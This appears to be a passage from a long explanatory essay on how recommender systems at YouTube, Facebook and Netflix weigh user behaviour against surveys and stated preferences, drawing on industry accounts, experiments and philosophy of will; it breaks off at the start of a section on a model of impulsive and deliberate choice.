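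YouTube doesn't always defer to what viewers say, either. Goodrow gave the example of people who report being very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. The company demotes such videos anyway, citing its responsibility to society.

The most detailed recent description of YouTube's ranking is Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*. YouTube had previously combined its predictions of clicks, watch time and other behavior with a formula that engineers designed and then tuned. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a model that learns how to combine them. They assume that a viewer looks down the list and, at each video, either clicks on it, leaves the page or moves on to the next one. With a single objective, the best order then follows from this score:

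$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{click})}{P(\text{click}) + P(\text{leave})} \times \text{lift}$$

The lift is how much more long-term satisfaction YouTube expects if a user clicks on the video than if she leaves without clicking on anything. Leaving still has some value because she may return later through another page.

Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance that she leaves and a lift of 3. Video B has a 4% chance of a click, a 1% chance that she leaves and a lift of 2. A scores 10/(10 + 10) × 3 = 1.5 and B scores 4/(4 + 1) × 2 = 1.6. B goes first, although A attracts more clicks and has the larger lift, because she is more likely to leave after being shown A, before she sees anything else.

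The first version raised YouTube's main satisfaction metric by 0.21% over the old formula, and accounting for viewers who leave added another 0.66%. YouTube launched the system on the page where people watch videos, then on its home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. Wu and colleagues define the goal as "user satisfaction on watches" but refer to an earlier paper for the details, so their results don't show how much of the metric comes from surveys. Engineers still have to choose the main objective and set minimum levels for the others.

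Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, similarly told interviewers that the company aims for long-term value to the user and judges it by whether people return and feel that the platform gave them value, PPC Land reports. He doesn't want to assume that all viewing time is valuable, since a viewer may keep watching a video for a payoff that never comes. He says that YouTube added satisfaction as a ranking signal to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to remarks quoted by Search Engine Journal.

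### Facebook and "meaningful" interaction

In February 2016, well before its best-known ranking change, Facebook announced that it was asking more than a thousand people a day to rate their feeds, and tens of thousands more to score individual posts from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. It said that likes, clicks, comments and shares didn't always show what mattered to people. It would now rank each post by how likely a person was to want it near the top of their feed, as well as by how likely they were to react to it.

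In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a new goal for the feed: "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that connecting with people we care about on social media can be good for wellbeing, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Adam Mosseri, then in charge of the feed, said Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed.

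In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published Facebook's weights from leaked internal documents. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for five, and a substantial comment or reshare for thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points based on the relationship between the people involved.

Facebook presented the change as good for wellbeing, but the change relied on comments and reshares, which are forms of engagement. Facebook used them because the research Zuckerberg cited contrasted active with passive use, and comments and reshares were the obvious record of active use across billions of posts. The change therefore favored active responses over watching and reading, which are also engagement. But a comment shows only that someone responded. A quarrel about immigration can draw as many long comments as news of a cousin's baby, and the points alone would then rank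 the two posts equally.

Facebook also had a commercial reason to want more comments. The Journal reported that employees had worried because people were commenting and posting less in 2017. This helps explain why the company was willing to give up some viewing time for more conversation, though it doesn't mean the concern for wellbeing was insincere.

The new weights affected what people published as well as what they saw. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, said many publishers had complained to the company that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. Facebook later removed some of the engagement terms from its ranking of political posts. Jonathan Stray, interviewed alongside Iyer, thought these were mainly the terms for comments and reshares, which had earned the most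 points in 2018.

In May 2019 Facebook announced that it was asking people which posts were worth their time and which friends they were closest to, and using the answers in ranking. According to Stray, platforms use such surveys because a click doesn't show what a person thought of an article after reading it.

Meta, formerly Facebook, still predicts both engagement and survey answers. In its published account of how Facebook ranks posts from the friends, groups and pages a person follows, Meta reports using more than 100 prediction models. It sorts the main ones into three tiers by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The top tier consists mostly of predicted engagement, including clicks, shares, viewing time and the number of further comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. It also includes the chance that the user will "meaningfully interact" with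 a post, which Meta defines as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time on it, although Zuckerberg had contrasted viewing time with meaningful interaction in 2018.

Meta puts its prediction that a person will find a post worth her time in the second group, whose models it tends to use less often. A predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's rank. Meta doesn't give the weights, but its grouping fits Iyer's 2024 statement that the dominant terms in ranking "are still engagement".

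### Repairs in opposite directions

Netflix, YouTube and Facebook each adopted a new signal to fix a fault in the previous one, but the changes went in opposite directions because the faults were different. Netflix wanted to know what people would play on a given evening, and their ratings of films turned out to be poor evidence of that. YouTube and Facebook already knew what people clicked on, but clicks turned out to be poor evidence of whether people were glad they had clicked. YouTube went to some trouble to collect five-star ratings of videos, although Netflix had retired its own five-star scale. These cases don't show that either behavior or statements are the more reliable signal in general.

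The companies were also more likely to notice a signal's faults if they reduced how much people used the service. Netflix found that predicted ratings were a weak signal by testing what people watched and whether they stayed with the service. Those tests would not have revealed the fault in a signal that was wrong about what people wanted but kept them coming back.

How serious that problem is depends on what counts as coming back. A Netflix member pays every month and can cancel, so staying is at least partly a judgment that the service is worth the money, though she may also have forgotten the subscription or be keeping it for her children. Opening YouTube or Facebook is free, and a person can do it ten times a day out of habit, even on days when she has resolved not to.

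## The view that behavior shows what people want

Platforms rely on behavior partly because it is easy to collect, but some people argue that platforms would be right to rely on it even if surveys were just as easy. Mark Zuckerberg expressed the attitude behind this view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, while discussing AI companions. He said that people are smart and "know what's valuable in their lives". In his experience, when a designer thinks a product is bad for people who find it valuable, the designer is usually wrong and hasn't yet understood what they get from it.

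### Choices cost something

The argument for trusting behavior has four steps.

1. A choice costs something. Someone who watches a two-hour action film gives up two hours and whatever else she could have done with them. Telling a survey that she loves documentaries costs her almost nothing.
2. People answer partly to look good, to themselves as well as to others.
3. So when a person's choices and answers conflict, her choices are better evidence of what she prefers.
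4. People are glad to have what they prefer in this sense, so a platform serves them by supplying it.

Some choices require people to give up much more than others. Going to the cinema takes money and an evening, while watching the next video in a feed takes a few seconds. If the video starts by itself, the only effort is in stopping it. Still, the hours add up, and a person who spends them on action films gives up other things they could have done with that time.

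Platform staff have seen signs that people distort their survey answers. Several participants at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that users often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger other people. Survey researchers have long asked about other people to avoid certain biases. People also rarely choose anything below a four on five-point scales, so their answers barely distinguish a decent post from an excellent one.

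Philosophers have a related doubt about what people say is best. *Weakness of Will*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Joseph, who freely takes one option although he supposedly judges another to be better, all things considered. According to the entry, this is puzzling enough to make us question the description. Perhaps Joseph thinks his choice is better for him in the circumstances, and believes only that most people would call the other one better. On this reading, the subscriber who saved a documentary on Wednesday chose what she thought a sensible person would watch, and on Saturday she watched what she had wanted all along.

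Another argument for relying on behavior is that platforms have few survey answers. They use models to predict what people would have said, but one platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers. Platforms also have to predict clicks, but they can check those predictions against far more data.

A US federal court accepted a version of this argument in 2025, when it rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly. The commission had cited surveys showing negative feelings about Meta as evidence that its apps had got worse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court found that the answers mainly reflected the tone of media coverage and weren't useful evidence of quality. The commission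 also complained that Meta had neglected posts from friends and family. The court's opinion, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), reports that Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram viewing friends' content. The court saw Meta's shift toward strangers' videos as a response to what consumers prefer. Because this was an antitrust case, the court didn't have to decide whether people were glad they had spent their time on those videos.

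### When people get the feed they ask for

Social media platforms can test this view fairly directly by giving people the kind of feed they say they want. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, without ranking them by what the user is likely to click on. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies typically reply that users claim to prefer an unranked feed but always engage less when they have one.

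There is good evidence that people engage less with chronological feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on these feeds for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, and the effects lasted for months or years. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Facebook had similar results in 2014, according to an account by the journalist Will Oremus quoted in the blog post *Revealed preference for donuts*. When Facebook let people turn ranking off, they spent less time in the feed, posted less often and eventually logged in less often.

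The best-known public experiment took place around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned some consenting users to chronological feeds and left the others with the default ranking. The experiment had 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Over three months, the chronological feed cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Prithvi Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Someone who believes behavior shows what people want could argue that these users turned to other apps for what the chronological feed no longer gave them.

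But they may have left because this particular chronological feed was a poor one. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* says that Facebook's stock of posts only works well with ranking. A chronological feed shows a user posts from every group she has joined and doesn't limit people who post constantly. It also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds. The expert still concluded that chronological feeds aren't a reasonable alternative. The ranked feed also used more than predicted engagement, including measures of quality, so the experiment doesn't show how a feed based on engagement alone would have done.

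The YouGov poll gives defenders some support. Among the heaviest users of social media, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones, so the people who know these feeds best lean toward them. People who like ranked feeds may use them more, or heavy use may teach people to like them. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on YouGov's findings from the end of August, suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. It also notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly tied to age, so age may explain some of the difference.

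Heavy users, the group that likes ranking most, also count for more in the data of a platform that learns from time spent than they do in a poll. Suppose, for illustration, that they are a fifth of all users and account for 60% of the hours. The poll's totals would then imply that lighter users prefer chronological feeds by about 48% to 21.5%. Weighting people by their hours instead of counting them equally would shrink the overall lead for chronological feeds from 20 points to 7.

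An experiment on X raises a harder problem for the view. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that 24% of their participants were using the chronological feed. They then paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

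These people had chosen not to use the default feed, yet they tended to use X more when someone paid them to try that feed. A person who keeps no biscuits at home but eats them at a friend's house has made a similar pair of choices. The argument for trusting behavior doesn't establish which choice shows what the person wants. If anything, it favors the choice of feed, because it gives more weight to choices that take effort, and scrolling took very little.

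Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, which is weak evidence either way because ranking changes rarely move such broad measures enough to detect. But the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and people kept following these accounts after the ranking was switched off. This is a bigger problem for the view, because the platform helped to produce follows that look like free choices in the data.

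Defaults can also have a large influence. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn it on, 0.72% did so. When it was on from the start, 35% left it on. People's feelings about like counts are unlikely to have differed that much between the two versions. Hutchinson reports that Australia's government plans to require users to opt into algorithmic feeds. If most Australians then leave the chronological feed in place, their behavior will appear to show that they prefer it.

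### Huckleberry Finn's better impulse

Someone who holds this view can accept that the subscriber sincerely meant to watch the documentary and still take her choice on Saturday as better evidence of what she wants. In *Unprincipled Virtue*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly explains how an impulse can express a person's values better than her plan does. One of her examples is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he lies to protect Jim instead, and afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

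Akrasia means acting against one's own better judgment, and the usual example is someone who knows what is right but is too weak to do it. Huck does the right thing by acting against a bad judgment. Arpaly calls this "inverse akrasia", according to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. She thinks such people can be rational as well as good. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she argues that a person is sometimes more rational acting against her best judgment than following it. Careful deliberation can start from false beliefs, and an impulse can respond to something the person has noticed but can't yet put into words.

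Similarly, a man whose family taught him that love stories are silly might fill his watch queue with business lectures but keep watching romances, which move him and help him understand his own marriage. His viewing reflects what he cares about better than his queue does, so a service that followed the queue instead would favor his family's values over his own.

Arpaly claims only that such cases exist, which leaves open how common they are. The Metapsychology review suggests that her point holds when a person's judgment rests on ignorance, bias or some other error. A service would need to know why the man made his plans to decide whether to trust his choices over them, and his viewing history doesn't contain that information. Huck's impulse was also dangerous to act on, whereas the impulse to watch one more video is usually the easiest to follow.

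*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lesson Arpaly draws from it. This objection affects how we judge Huck, but the example of the man with the romances doesn't depend on the novel.

### Whose idea of "should"?

Another objection to ranking by "should" is that it would impose highbrow taste on everyone else. The research on films is vulnerable to this objection because volunteers, not the customers who rented the films, scored them for seriousness in the rental study. A service that promoted films with high scores might recommend a war documentary to a nurse home from a night shift because strangers had rated it as serious. Zuckerberg made a broader version of this point to Patel, saying that deciding in advance that something isn't good "often cuts off value". He expects people to eventually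 find the words to explain why some uses of AI that now carry a stigma are worthwhile.

The charge of paternalism is strong against a score that other people set. It is much weaker if the nurse herself has asked for more documentaries, because then the service would be following her request. To maintain the charge, a defender of the view has to say that she asked for them only because educated people admire them. That may be true of some people, but telling her so is also rather paternalistic.

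Platforms already use some scores that are the same for every viewer. Cunningham and colleagues describe "quality" measures that come from paid raters, models trained on human judgments or simple rules. YouTube, for example, once demoted videos that it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Three weeks later, watch time had fallen by 0.5%, which fits the charge of snobbery. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. If behavior shows what people want, the viewers wanted fewer of these videos than their clicks had suggested.

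### Choosing something and being glad of it

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from choosing something to being glad to have it. Mark Zuckerberg came close to stating this step when he testified that "if something is valuable, people will use it more", as reported in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg testifies in social media addiction trial*. The case for ranking by behavior depends on the converse, that if people use something more, it is valuable to them. Zuckerberg's claim may well be true, but people might also use an app more because it keeps interrupting them.

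Zuckerberg had described an exception himself in 2018, in a post that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He wrote that as content gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules, people engage with it more on average, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Patel, who calls himself "pretty libertarian" about such things, said in the interview that he wasn't sure people on TikTok would say they were happy with how much time they spent there.

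YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* reports that 46% of British social media users say they want to cut down, rising to 67% among those who spend three hours or more a day on it. In a separate poll, the heaviest American users lean toward algorithmic feeds. The two polls cover different countries and questions, but a person can like what an algorithm picks and still want to see less of it.

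Defenders of this view can reply that people who keep returning to a service for months are choosing it, even if a single click proves little. A misleading headline can fool someone briefly, but a person who gets nothing from a service has hundreds of chances to stop using it. A Facebook experiment supports this argument. The company removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, and the biggest effect came from dropping the measures against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Facebook could therefore tell from long-term behavior, without a survey, that the feed was worse, even though short-term behavior had favored it.

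This reply works less well for the British heavy users, who return every day and say they would like to cut back. A defender can discount their answers, since wanting to spend less time on one's phone is a respectable thing to tell a pollster and saying so requires no sacrifice. But if every complaint is dismissed as an attempt to look good, no survey could ever count against the view. Some behavior still could, such as deleting an app or paying for software that locks the user out of it. A person who does this has given something up to act on her complaint, and by the view's own standard that is better evidence than a survey answer. It also conflicts with her earlier behavior, the hours she spent on the app the week before.

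## The view that considered statements should outrank behavior

On the view that considered statements should outrank behavior, a recommender should follow what a person says she wants, if she has thought about it, even when her clicks suggest otherwise. If she deletes an app and reinstalls it a week later, a log of her actions doesn't show which decision she agrees with, but she could tell the platform.

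### Wanting a desire to win

The philosophical basis for this view comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes having a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A novelist who wants to feel a gambler's craving in order to describe it, but doesn't want it to make her gamble, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

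Frankfurt's best-known examples are drug addicts. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the unwilling addict as someone who wants to take the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire, but takes the drug anyway. The "wanton" addict has the same two desires but no preference about which one she acts on. In Rostbøll's account of the theory, the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug.

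Suppose three viewers are watching short clips at midnight, and each wants both to see another and to sleep. The first would like her wish to sleep to win, the second doesn't care which wins, and the third, who is on holiday, is glad that the wish to watch is stronger. If each watches for another hour, the data will show the same watch time for all three, but only the first resembles the unwilling addict. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes real viewers like her, who report feeling "sucked down a rabbit hole" on platforms such as YouTube and watching at length what they themselves consider mediocre.

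The midnight viewer's conflict differs from present bias, in which a person's preference changes between two dates, because she can disown her desire while she is acting on it. Nobody is stopping her from putting down the phone, but by Frankfurt's standard her will isn't free. In a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, he says a person exercises freedom of the will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions".

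In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies this hierarchy to recommenders. He imagines skipping one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. Those twelve seconds look the same whether he enjoys such videos, thought the second one was a waste of time but it caught his eye, hated it, or stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him.

The argument against relying on behavior can then be put as three premises and a conclusion:

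- A person can act on a desire that she doesn't want to act on.
- A record of behavior shows which desire won, but not whether she wanted it to win.
- A recommender trained on such records learns which items lead to the same result and shows her more of them.
- So when her desires conflict, the recommender sides with one part of her against another.

More data won't fix the error that arises when a person keeps watching clips she says she doesn't want. Random influences, such as a talkative spouse who interrupts good and bad videos alike, average out over thousands of videos. The pull of the unwanted clips skews the data in the same direction every night, so more data only reinforces the error. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) describes the same fault in methods that infer a person's goals from her actions. Those methods commonly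 treat departures from her best choice as random noise, so they may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit really prefers to smoke.

The conclusion doesn't establish which part of her ought to win. Her statements should outrank her behavior only if her reflective judgment has a better claim to represent her than the desire that won. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why it should. A second-order volition is itself a desire, and a person can have further desires about it. Frankfurt had proposed that she ends this series by making a "decisive commitment" to one of her desires, which Watson called arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded this account was "terribly obscure".

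Recommender designers can give considered statements priority over behavior without assuming that they reveal a person's "true self". They need only the weaker premise that a considered judgment usually takes into account more of what matters to the person. When the midnight viewer says at breakfast that the hour wasn't worth it, she has taken into account that she enjoyed some of the clips. Her urge to watch the next clip didn't take into account how she would feel in the morning, so her later judgment is better evidence of what she wants. This supports a general rule, with exceptions where false beliefs or a bad upbringing cancel the advantage of reflection. Huckleberry Finn, for example, had been taught that helping Jim escape slavery was wrong, but he helped him anyway.

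### What researchers proposed to ask

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, brought the argument to a leading conference on recommender systems. By behaviorism they meant designers' habits of preferring clicks to ratings, judging systems by what users did instead of surveying them, and ignoring what people said when it disagreed with their behavior. One of their examples came from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key metric was whether people watched, and it couldn't distinguish members who got value from the service from those who were addicted to it.

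When someone says she wants one thing but chooses another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations. She may not understand her own desires, in which case a recommender is right to ignore what she says. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behavior, in which case recommendations based on that behavior will reinforce it. The obvious way to find out which is true is to ask whether she is content with what she did, which means relying on what she says to settle the question.

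They want to keep using behavioral data. They quote Amatriain's view that behavioral signals work better than explicit ones "almost always", and accept that this holds for many current applications. They are interested in the remaining cases, such as when a person wants to eat better, change her taste in music or escape a feed full of "hate-reads".

Ekstrand and Willemsen would ask for users' views at four points. Before a system exists, people say what they want it to help them do. Later they choose among algorithms, state goals and preferences as they use the system, and report what they thought of its recommendations. The goals matter most here, because a goal can call for things the person has never chosen. An energy-saving recommender that Willemsen helped design ranks measures by difficulty, with switching off the lights rated much easier than buying an efficient washing machine, and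 suggests ones that fit what each person can manage.

Lyngs and colleagues imagine a conversation in which executives at a company called Gamaface propose different questions to ask users. Randy, a libertarian, would keep engagement as a metric but occasionally ask people to rate, from 1 to 10, how close they are to doing what they most want to do, given their options. He assumes that an addicted user would give a low answer. Harald, who studies users, replies that people often regret what they thought they wanted at the time. He would show users a timeline of their past activity and ask how closely each part matched what their ideal self would do.

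The midnight viewer might pass Randy's test but fail Harald's, because she may sincerely rate another clip at half past twelve as what she most wants, then wish at breakfast that she had gone to bed.

Nichola, the company's ethicist, does not fully trust either answer. She would guide younger users by what more experienced people chose and regretted, or by experts the users choose. Her approach no longer treats the user's own statement as the authority, so paternalism is again a serious objection. Lyngs and colleagues describe an early case of this problem from the 1960s, when Warren Teitelman designed software to do what users meant instead of what they typed. Critics replied that it did what Teitelman meant. The paper leaves the executives' dispute open and favors letting users choose how a system infers their preferences.

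*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) restates the case in terms of behavioral economics. Algorithms observe what people choose in the moment, not what they prefer "in foresight or hindsight", so they learn to supply what people want right then instead of what they think they should choose. They also learn from habits that people no longer endorse and from choices that resulted from defaults.

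Their film example is weakly supported. They write that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream the lowbrow ones its algorithm recommends. For this they cite Milkman and colleagues' study of DVD rentals from Quickflix, which found that customers put off serious films only slightly and can't show what a streaming algorithm does.

An audit of Facebook gives them better support. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the News Feed's ranking in India was biased against posts by Hindu friends of Muslim users and by Muslim friends of Hindu users. Facebook's friend suggestions, which it trained on less automatic behavior, showed no detectable bias of this kind. The two products differ in other ways, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of automatic behavior. But it suggests that some behavior is more considered than other behavior, and that a platform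 could give deliberate acts more weight without asking users what they want.

Morewedge and colleagues propose adding surveys and other self-reports to the goals that an algorithm optimizes, observing behavior over longer periods, and training on data from people who decide well. They reject relying on statements alone. Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, warns that an algorithm optimized only for what people think they should choose could destroy demand for the service. In his example of a better balance, Netflix wouldn't recommend only sitcoms and action films, based on a viewer's history, when she has asked for new science documentaries.

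### Borrowed ideals and leading questions

People who favor relying on behavior point out that a viewer who asks for documentaries may be repeating an ideal she doesn't hold. Kim and colleagues had participants build feeds for invented users, partly so that nobody would have to judge their own habits in front of an interviewer.

Behavior can also follow other people's ideals while a person's own wishes stay private. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and goes to work every day, although on reflection she wants to be a painter. Similarly, someone using a recommender might share serious articles that her colleagues will see and tell nobody that she would like more comedy.

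This objection doesn't defeat the view, but it does limit which statements should count. When people speak publicly or in general terms, as in "I like documentaries", they have a strong reason to make themselves sound admirable. In private they have no one else to impress, though they may still flatter themselves. That is harder to do when the question is about the three hours they spent on the platform last night.

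Answers also shift with wording. Lyngs and colleagues note that people may prefer different options when a question presents them as losses instead of gains. A platform that asks which topics to remove could therefore produce a different feed from one that asks which topics to keep. Some apparent shifts are harmless because the questions are about different things. A viewer can consistently say that a film about a famine was worth her time and that she doesn't want another like it.

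A deeper problem is that asking about a preference can create it. Brown accepts this, citing psychological research, and suggests that the lawyer in his example might have begun to want to paint only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practicing law. A wish that starts this way can still become her own if it lasts. Some people take such cases to show that there is no true preference, but the view that considered statements should outrank behavior doesn't need one if people's answers are stable enough to act on.

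Behavior, like stated preferences, can depend on how a choice is presented. In an example from Morewedge and colleagues, people save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it reduces their present income. An algorithm trained on the first group would infer that people like to save, and one trained on the second would infer that they don't. This shows that both kinds of evidence are fragile, but it gives no reason to rank statements above behavior. A platform could ask people again a week later in different words and give little weight to answers that change. Where most answers change, as they may for kinds of content people have never seen, the view fails because there is no settled statement to follow.

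People are also poor at explaining their preferences. Morewedge and colleagues compare making an intuitive choice to seeing that a salad is green. A person can report the result, that "those nachos are better", but often has no access to the process behind it. This is a reason to doubt surveys that ask why people like things or what kinds of things they like, but it applies much less to asking whether a particular video was any good, since people only have to report the result.

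### Tired evenings and second thoughts

People planning ahead can overlook how tired they will be. Morewedge and colleagues acknowledge that people may value learning about the economy and the climate but feel that entertainment and sports are all they can handle after work. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) makes the broader point that most preferences depend on the user's context, including her mood, her companions and what she is doing. In the invented example of comedies and dramas, people did better by choosing on the night than they would have by sticking to their plan.

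This objection succeeds when the only statement is a title saved to a queue. The subscriber who saved a documentary on Wednesday didn't say what she would want if she was exhausted on Saturday, so her plan shouldn't overrule her choice. But people can state plans with conditions, such as light films on weeknights and no short clips after eleven. They can also allow for tiredness when they judge a choice afterwards, because by then they know how tired they were. The midnight viewer, for example, knows she was tired and still wishes she had stopped.

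Platforms can now act on conditions of this kind. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model uses a request in the user's own words to estimate how she would judge particular items. The system then weighs these estimates alongside engagement and the other usual signals. Kim and colleagues point out that no platform can ask about every item a person sees, so it helps that one request can cover thousands. But the more a request covers, the more it becomes another plan made in advance, and the more often it will apply in situations the user didn't foresee.

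Reflection before an event can also disagree with reflection after it. Suppose a man decides to watch one episode of a series but watches four. At two in the morning he says it was a wonderful evening, but at work the next day he wishes he had stopped at one. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether to count a person's most recent view or some average over a day, a week or a year, and they find no agreed answer. Their ethicist adds that regret is a poor guide, because someone who regrets a choice might have regretted the alternative more, and people without regrets may just not know what they missed.

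Some of these conflicts disappear once we separate whether a series is good from how much of it to watch. At two in the morning, the viewer knows more about the series, and the next day he knows more about the downsides of watching four episodes. He can think both that the series is excellent and that one episode is enough on a weeknight. The possible combinations for something a person watched are as follows.

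| Beforehand | Afterwards | What the view supports |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't want it | Not worth it | Show less of it, despite the viewing |
| Didn't want it | Glad of it | Nothing definite, so ask again |
| Wanted it | Not worth it | Usually the later answer, which rests on having seen it |
| Wanted it | Glad of it | Show more of it, as behavior also suggests |

The conflict in the second row can persist. Someone may resolve every Monday to watch less football, watch it every Saturday, be glad every Sunday that he did, and make the same resolution on Monday. His resolution and his Sunday judgment are both considered, and both concern the same use of his time, so a rule that considered statements outrank behavior can't choose between them. This defeats the claim that everything a person says on reflection comes from one reflective self. The first row remains the clearest case for the view,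 because the person's judgments before and after the act agree with each other and conflict only with the act.

### The statements that should count

The most defensible version of this view gives priority to specific, recent and private statements about particular items or uses. For example, a viewer might privately tell the service that last night's clips weren't worth the hour and that she doesn't want them at that time of night. She is judging something she has just done, so she doesn't need a theory of her own taste, and her tastes and evenings haven't changed much since. When her statement conflicts with her watch time, the service has good reason to follow the statement, because the watch time is equally consistent with enjoying the hour and regretting it.

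A list of interests that a user ticked at sign-up three years ago has no claim to outrank her behavior. Strictly, neither does a platform's prediction of what she would say, because a statement's authority comes from her having considered the matter, and a model can estimate her answer from other people's answers without her doing so. Where such predictions match real answers poorly, as they did at one platform, a ranking based on them would often contradict the stated preferences it was meant to follow.

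Even if considered statements outrank behavior, a recommender system would still rely on behavior for most rankings. Users rarely state a considered view on which of two thrillers should come first, and their past viewing is a reasonable guide. The priority of statements also has to be open to revision, since even a private and specific answer can repeat a family's prejudice. A man whose family taught him to look down on love stories might ask for fewer romances. The service could follow his request, offer him one some months later and ask what he thought of it.

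The documentary the subscriber saved on Wednesday should count for little against the action film she watched on Saturday. If the service asks on Sunday and she says she enjoyed the film, it has no reason to correct her. If she says she wanted the documentary and watched the film because it was at the top of the screen, the service should put the documentary there next time.

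## The view that both signals are clues to a hidden value

When behavior conflicts with considered statements, some people trust the behavior and some trust the statements. Other researchers treat a person's clicks and survey answers as imperfect evidence of a hidden value, the amount of good each item does her. Nobody can observe this value directly, so on their view a platform should work out how it gives rise to the behavior and answers the platform records, and then infer the value from those records.

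*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who sits down in front of a bowl of potato chips and soon finds that he has eaten nearly all of them. The host could conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl. The guest might be pleased, or he might be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. With a bowl of salad, a refill would probably be fine. The host means well, and the only mistake is assuming that the guest wants whatever he eats. Kleinberg and his co-authors likewise assume a platform that only wants its users to be happy, so none of the problems in their model come from pursuing advertising revenue.

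### An impulsive system and a deliberate one

The model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 is deliberate and compares staying on the platform with whatever else she could be doing. The split could reflect present bias, as in the film rentals, or acting without thinking, and the model works the same way in either case.

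After each item, system 1 reacts first. If the item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

A simplified version of the paper's model shows the basic problem. Suppose every item in a feed is worth the same to the user, and she leaves the first time she deliberates (system 2) instead of acting on impulse. If she continues on impulse with probability *p* after each item, she sees 1/(1 − *p*) items on average.

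- In feed A, each item is worth 5 to her and costs 3 in time, and *p* is 0.5. She sees 2 items and gains 2 × (5 − 3) = 4.
- In feed B, each item is worth 2 and also costs 3, and *p* is 0.9. She sees 10 items and loses 10 × (3 − 2) = 10.

A platform that counts items viewed would choose feed B. But if the user foresees this, she never opens feed B, so she views 2 items on feed A and none on feed B. Her foresight makes engagement a much safer guide to value in this simplified case, because she opens a feed only if its items are worth more to her than what she gives up to view them, and every further item then adds to her gain. Engagement and value can conflict for a user who plans ahead only if the model allows her to reach a point where she has seen enough.

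### When more engagement means less value

The full model does this with four quantities:

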